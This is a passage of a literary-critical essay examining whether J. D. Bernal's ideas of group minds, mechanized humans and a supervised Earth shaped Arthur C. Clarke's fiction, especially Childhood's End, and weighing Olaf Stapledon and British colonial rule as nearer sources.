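Only the novel includes this history of the aliens. Poole (2018), in *The Myth of Progress*, explains that Kubrick dropped the narration meant to make the film's plot clear. He also quotes Kubrick saying in 1970 that the aliens put Bowman in "a human zoo", Bernal's phrase for the future Earth. The shared phrase is weak evidence of a link, because Desmond Morris had published a popular book called *The Human Zoo* the year before. Clarke's papers in Washington include drafts of the novel, which would be a sensible place to look for Bernal's name.

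Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* quotes both passages as Clarke's own philosophy and does not mention Bernal. Clarke used the account of the aliens again nearly thirty years later in *3001 The Final Odyssey*. The wording is almost the same, except that their new homes are made of metal and gemstone instead of metal and plastic.

### Machines that succeed us

In December 1968, a few months after the novel appeared, Clarke wrote about thinking machines again in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy, this time without mentioning Bernal. He argues that the brain is itself a machine, so there is no reason in principle why another machine should not think. Once machines become intelligent, he expects them to improve themselves, with each generation lasting perhaps a few months, until they are far more intelligent than people. The mathematician I. J. Good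 had called such a device an ultraintelligent machine and "the last invention that man need make". Clarke stresses "need" because he thinks people freed from necessity will have to decide what they want to live for.

Humans in the essay remain biological, without operations or joining machines, and become rare. Clarke suggests that a world run by machines might need no more than a million people, who would live in mobile homes on a planet that had mostly returned to wilderness. The machines would pursue their own purposes in the background. He compares the human and machine societies to the Amish of Pennsylvania and the modern country around them, and thinks the two could coexist for centuries. Eventually the machines might leave for the stars, and people would have to run their own affairs again.

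Bernal's altered humans also left for space while unaltered humans kept the Earth. But because they had once been ordinary humans, Bernal could present their success as humanity's own. The machines in Clarke's Playboy piece are made by humans but were never human themselves. Clarke is content with that, and ends by suggesting that our role may be to create God rather than worship him, after which "It will be time to play."

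Clarke never settled on one of these futures. In *Profiles* the mechanized human is a stage on the way to the successor machine, and in the 1968 essay he skips that stage. He brought the two together in "A Meeting with Medusa" (1971), a novella about Howard Falcon, the captain of a giant airship. Falcon barely survives a crash, and surgeons rebuild him. Years later he pilots a balloon through the atmosphere of Jupiter and meets enormous floating animals. Clarke reveals only at the end that a metal cylinder has replaced most of Falcon's body, and that he can live equally well in space or under water.

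Falcon closely resembles the injured physiologist in Bernal's fable, who also ends up in a cylinder. The story also fits Bernal's claim that such a person would be better suited to space than anyone else. By 1971 Clarke had known Bernal's book for at least nine years and had urged someone to reprint it, so he could have borrowed from it. But he is not known to have credited Bernal for the story, and by then surgeons were implanting artificial parts and other writers had made cyborgs familiar. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that Clarke borrowed from Bernal, but he probably did to some extent, and the cylinder is the best evidence.

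Falcon's future is less like the one Bernal imagined. He expects machines to become the real masters of space and sees himself as an ambassador between them and the humans they will supersede. Bernal's mechanized humans could escape their isolation by joining their brains together, but Falcon has nobody to join.

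## Does the ending of Childhood's End come from Bernal?

*Childhood's End* opens in the late twentieth century, as the United States and the Soviet Union prepare to launch their first manned rockets. Enormous alien ships appear over the world's major cities. The aliens, whom people call the Overlords, stop the space race and govern Earth through the United Nations. The chief Overlord, Karellen, deals only with Secretary-General Stormgren and hides his body for fifty years. When he finally shows himself, he has horns, leathery wings and a barbed tail, like the Devil.

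Under the Overlords, people enjoy peace and plenty but lose much of their ambition in art and science. More than a century after the ships arrived, the two Greggson children develop psychic powers, and the change spreads to children everywhere. Karellen admits that he serves the Overmind, a cosmic group mind that has sent him to prepare humanity to join it. The children merge into a single mind, no more babies are born, and many of the parents kill themselves. Jan Rodricks, who had stowed away on an Overlord ship, returns as the last man alive and watches the children destroy the Earth as they leave.

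Clarke wrote the beginning of the novel long before the rest, as "Guardian Angel", a story from July 1946 about Karellen, Stormgren and the secret of the Overlords' appearance. Two versions came out in 1950, one of which the writer James Blish had altered without Clarke's knowledge. According to Živković's *Utopia in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (1975), Clarke used his own version for the novel. He drafted the novel between February and December 1952, revised it in January 1953, and was still working on the last chapter that April.

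The Overmind seems to be absent from the story. According to Goldman, in *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord*, the story supplied Part One of the novel and the first few pages of Part Two, ending when Karellen reveals himself. Goldman finds two themes, humanity's right to choose its own future and the puzzle of a benevolent devil, and describes no Overmind or merging children. Samuelson (1973), in *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?*, also considers it basically the same story as Part One, with less background and some poor repartee that Clarke later cut. In Part One Karellen does call himself a civil servant carrying out a colonial policy that others made, but that suggests a government rather than a group mind. So Clarke had put Earth under alien supervision by 1946 and probably added the Overmind in 1952.

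### The case for Bernal

An argument that Bernal influenced the novel needs three premises:

1. Clarke could have known Bernal's book when he wrote the novel.

2. The two works share specific features: a group mind that ends individuality, a humanity split in two, a supervised Earth, and the shedding of matter.

3. No nearer source explains these features.

Clarke had more opportunity to know of *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* than his own remarks about Bernal suggest. The English philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon named Bernal and the book in the preface to his novel *Star Maker*, calling it a "fascinating little book". Clarke had admired Stapledon since 1931, and he had heard of *Star Maker* by 1943, when C. S. Lewis complained to him in a letter that it ended in "sheer devil worship". It would be surprising if he had not read it. Clarke also expected Bernal to lecture to the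 British Interplanetary Society in 1951. This evidence does not show that he had read Bernal's book, but he probably knew that it existed before he invented the Overmind, and perhaps before he wrote "Guardian Angel".

The group mind is the most obvious shared feature, though members of Bernal's compound mind keep some individuality and Clarke's children keep none. Karellen compares the change to crystals forming around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. Another Overlord, Rashaverak, compares human minds to islands that are joined beneath the sea and would be one continent if the water vanished. If he is right, the connections between minds already exist, whereas Bernal's engineers have to build them. The Overmind also includes many races from different worlds, while Bernal wrote only about minds that began as human.

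In SF Encyclopedia's entry on Bernal, the critic John Clute compares the "state of ecstasy" that Bernal expected with the experience of the group minds in Clarke's fiction. Clute writes that science-fiction writers mined Bernal's book for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant of this small work", but he does not say whether Clarke knew it. The comparison also fits Childhood's End poorly, because the reader never learns what the children feel, only that Jan sees their faces as "emptier than the faces of the dead".

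The split in humanity is a weaker match. Bernal imagined two kinds of people existing for ages, one on Earth and the other in space. Clarke divides parents from their children, and the older kind dies out within a lifetime. In Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi*, law professor Hank Greely calls the surviving adults a "zombie species", meaning that they are alive but can have no successors of their own kind. Bernal hoped that dividing humanity between Earth and space would avoid such a replacement.

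The supervised Earth is the closest match of the four. Like the keepers of Bernal's "human zoo", the Overlords keep people comfortable, hide their real purpose and study them. Samuelson points out that they use New Athens, an island colony that artists founded to escape the general boredom, to watch the most gifted children. But Bernal's keepers would preserve the old humanity indefinitely, while the Overlords look after it only until its children are ready to leave.

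Clarke also had a more familiar model for alien rule. Candelaria, in *The Overlord's Burden*, argues that the Overlords are idealized British colonial administrators. They leave the United Nations in place and give orders through its Secretary-General, much as Britain governed many colonies through existing rulers, a system called indirect rule. Karellen's affection for Stormgren, which Stormgren compares to a man's affection for an intelligent dog, resembles the paternal attitude of colonial officials. Some of Candelaria's evidence is thin, such as Karellen's perfect English, but Clarke makes the comparison openly. His narrator says that people felt as a cultured Indian must have felt under the British Raj, and an Overlord remarks that "the case of India is particularly instructive". Clarke wrote "Guardian Angel" about a year before Britain left India.

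Benevolent masters were not a rare idea either. Goldman compares "Guardian Angel" with Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines quietly run the world for its own good. Asimov's story came out in June 1950, two months after Clarke's was first published, so they almost certainly arrived at the theme separately.

Karellen believes that the Overmind long ago "left the tyranny of matter behind". Clarke used the phrase again fifteen years later to describe the makers of the monolith in *2001*. The later passage probably owes something to Bernal, but the best evidence for this is the order of its stages. That evidence doesn't apply to *Childhood's End*, which has no machine stage. The children go straight from ordinary bodies to a bodiless existence, and turn the Earth into energy to power their departure.

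Clarke did not take the four features from Bernal as a set. He already had the supervised Earth in 1946, apparently without the other three, and he added those about six years later when he needed to continue the story. This counts against the argument that the combination matters more than any single feature because few books before 1953 contained all four. Clarke may still have taken the three later features from Bernal.

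### Where Clarke reverses Bernal

In Bernal's future, adults choose to change themselves. In Clarke's novel, the change happens to children too young to understand it, and nobody asks them or their parents. When George Greggson asks what he and his wife should do about their children, Rashaverak answers, "Enjoy them while you may." Parents cannot refuse the change, and no group of humanizers can keep the old way of life going.

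The means of transformation also differ. Karellen describes "a transformation of the mind, not of the body", and it involves no surgeons or engineers. Clarke took psychic powers more seriously in the early 1950s than he did later. Greely points out that this was less eccentric then than it seems now, because J. B. Rhine's laboratory at Duke University had spent the 1930s and 1940s testing for extrasensory perception, and many people considered the work real science. Rhine is therefore a more likely influence on this part of the novel than Bernal, who wanted to join brains with wires and radio.

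In the novel, research is also a danger. Karellen explains that human scientists studying the paranormal were close to success and might have released something capable of harming minds far beyond Earth. The Overlords came partly to stop them. Bernal, by contrast, worried that people would lose their nerve and abandon research, which he saw as the only way to reach the group mind.

The Overlords are the greatest difference between Clarke's ending and Bernal's ideas. They can cross interstellar space and remake a planet's atmosphere and gravity, and Jan finds their adopted world devoted to the pursuit of knowledge. Yet they keep their individuality and can never join the Overmind, a condition Clarke calls an "evolutionary cul-de-sac". Bernal thought the unaltered human was the evolutionary dead end, but Clarke gives that position to the best scientists in the galaxy, while unprepared children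 join the Overmind.

Such an exact reversal could be deliberate, but there is no known sign that Clarke was thinking about Bernal in 1952. Clarke might have read Bernal, doubted that science could take people all the way, and written the Overlords in response. Writers often respond to a book by reversing its ideas, so the differences do not rule out influence. But a critic would need some sign that Clarke had Bernal in mind to treat the reversal as evidence. If likenesses and reversals both counted without one, almost any novel about the future of the mind would seem to show Bernal's influence.

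Clever beings shut out of something greater have other models too. Goldman compares the Overlords with Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who is proud of his free mind and grieves for the heaven he has lost. He does not claim that Clarke had the poem in mind, only that Milton shaped every later Satan in English. Clarke had given his aliens the shape of devils in 1946, and their resemblance to fallen angels readily suggests a story in which heaven is closed to them.

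Most editions of *Childhood's End* carry the notice, "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Goldman reports that Clarke explained the notice in a letter to the critic Thomas Clareson. He wanted readers to know that he still believed in the future he had described in *The Exploration of Space* (1951), where he wrote that with the first landings on Mars and Venus "the childhood of our race was over". In the novel, Karellen forbids people to leave Earth and announces that "the stars are not for Man". Clarke was therefore most anxious to disown an opinion that Bernal would also have rejected.

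### Stapledon as the nearer source

Clarke was thirteen when he discovered Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) in the public library at Minehead, his home town. The book is a history of eighteen human species over the next two billion years. In *Last and first man of vision* (Times Higher Education, 1995), his review of Robert Crossley's biography of Stapledon, Clarke recalled that he wrote a detailed synopsis of the whole book and copied out its five time scales before returning it. The biography's dust jacket quoted him, "No other book had a greater influence on my life," and in the review he called the statement accurate. By contrast, he is not known to have said when he first read Bernal.

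*Last and First Men* contains much of the material for the ending of *Childhood's End*. Stapledon's Martians are clouds of tiny living units that share a group mind, and his last human species can join telepathically into larger minds and, at rare moments, into a single mind of the whole race. In *Star Maker*, minds from many worlds join until they form a mind for the entire cosmos. This cosmic mind is closer to the Overmind than anything in Bernal, because it is telepathic, includes many species and grows by absorbing more of them. The match is imperfect, since Stapledon's last humans become individuals again after sharing a mind and Clarke's children never do.

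Stapledon's Great Brains, the fourth human species, are also in a predicament like the Overlords'. They are vast artificial intellects made of living tissue. They learn almost everything that intellect can discover, conclude that something essential is beyond them, and design a new species that can attain it. In his 1995 review, Clarke described them as sitting in "concrete igloos" while their mobile sense organs roamed the world. Clarke used the idea of remote sense organs in *Profiles of the Future*. Bernal had given them to his mechanized humans a year before Stapledon's book, but Clarke could have found even this idea first in Stapledon.

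Clarke and Stapledon met only once, on October 9, 1948, when Stapledon gave a lecture called "Interplanetary Man?" to the British Interplanetary Society at Clarke's invitation. In the discussion, Stapledon said that if a superior race ever turned the Earth into a reservation, humanity would lose the will to live and die out. The remark came too late to inspire the Overlords' rule, which Clarke had invented two years earlier. But Clarke was present, and he had not yet written the later parts of the novel, so the remark could have influenced his portrayal there of people who lose their sense of purpose under alien protection.

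Clarke opened the discussion by doubting that humans could ever take part in a galactic culture. He thought a civilization of even a dozen worlds would strain the human mind to its limit, and that a galactic society might be a thousand million times more complex. In the novel, Karellen gives a similar reason when he tells people the stars are not for them. Clarke may have disowned that opinion in 1953, but he had argued for something like it five years earlier.

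The American critic Leslie Fiedler preferred another of Stapledon's novels as the source. In *Odd John* (1935), a boy with superhuman abilities gathers others like him on a remote island, and they destroy it and themselves when the outside world closes in. In his 1983 book on Stapledon, Fiedler called Clarke the "most ardent and faithful" of Stapledon's disciples and claimed that *Childhood's End* made explicit the mythological meanings half hidden in *Odd John*. Some likenesses support him, including psychic children lost to ordinary humanity and an island community that blows itself up. But in Clarke's novel the parents destroy the island after the children have gone, and Stapledon's superhumans, unlike Clarke's children, remain strong individuals to the end.

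Clarke wrote that he was "startled and flattered" by this and "had absolutely no idea". He added that few writers know what they are up to until the critics condescend to tell them. He was plainly teasing Fiedler, but his reply shows that he had not set out to rework *Odd John*. He was not denying that Stapledon influenced the novel, and in the same review he called Stapledon one of his two gods, along with H. G. Wells.

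Most other critics also name Stapledon, usually without much proof. Reviewers compared Clarke with him as soon as the novel came out. Samuelson refers to "the Stapledonian fantasy of a group-mind" but cites no particular book or passage, and he does not mention Bernal. In the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Clarke, Clute and Peter Nicholls say that writers like Stapledon had a more telling influence on Clarke's treatment of transcendence than the fantasy writer Lord Dunsany did. They point to Stapledon again for *Childhood's End*, and leave out the comparison with Bernal that Clute makes elsewhere. None of these critics shows that Clarke took the Overmind from Stapledon, and Clarke is not known to have said that he did. Their case is still stronger than the case for Bernal, because Clarke certainly knew *Last and First Men* more than twenty years before he wrote the ending.

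Parts of Childhood's End therefore have nearer sources than Bernal. Stapledon accounts for the group mind better than Bernal does, and the British Empire accounts for the supervised Earth. Clarke had also already written about a bodiless mind in 1948. The split between parents and children has no clear source in either Bernal or Stapledon.

Bernal is unlikely to have influenced the novel indirectly, by giving Stapledon the idea of the group mind. Crossley, who had access to Stapledon's library and papers, says in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021) that Stapledon received Bernal's book as a gift in February 1936. By then *Last and First Men*, with its group minds, had been in print for more than five years. Stapledon could have borrowed a copy of Bernal's book in 1929, and his Martians, whose units communicate by radiation, resemble the scattered atoms that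 do so in Bernal's final vision. But Crossley gives no evidence of an earlier reading, and instead names Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927) as a rich source for *Last and First Men*. The human colonists of Venus in that essay have a sense for radio waves that keeps each of them under the constant influence of the community, so Bernal and Stapledon could both have started from Haldane.

Bernal's book did arrive in time to affect *Star Maker*, which Stapledon was then writing. As SF Encyclopedia says, Stapledon acknowledged the book's influence in his preface, but he thanks Bernal only for "certain ideas about artificial planets" (Stapledon, 1937), not for the joining of minds. Artificial planets are therefore the only idea that Stapledon is known to have taken from Bernal, and *Childhood's End* does not use them, because Karellen keeps humanity on Earth.
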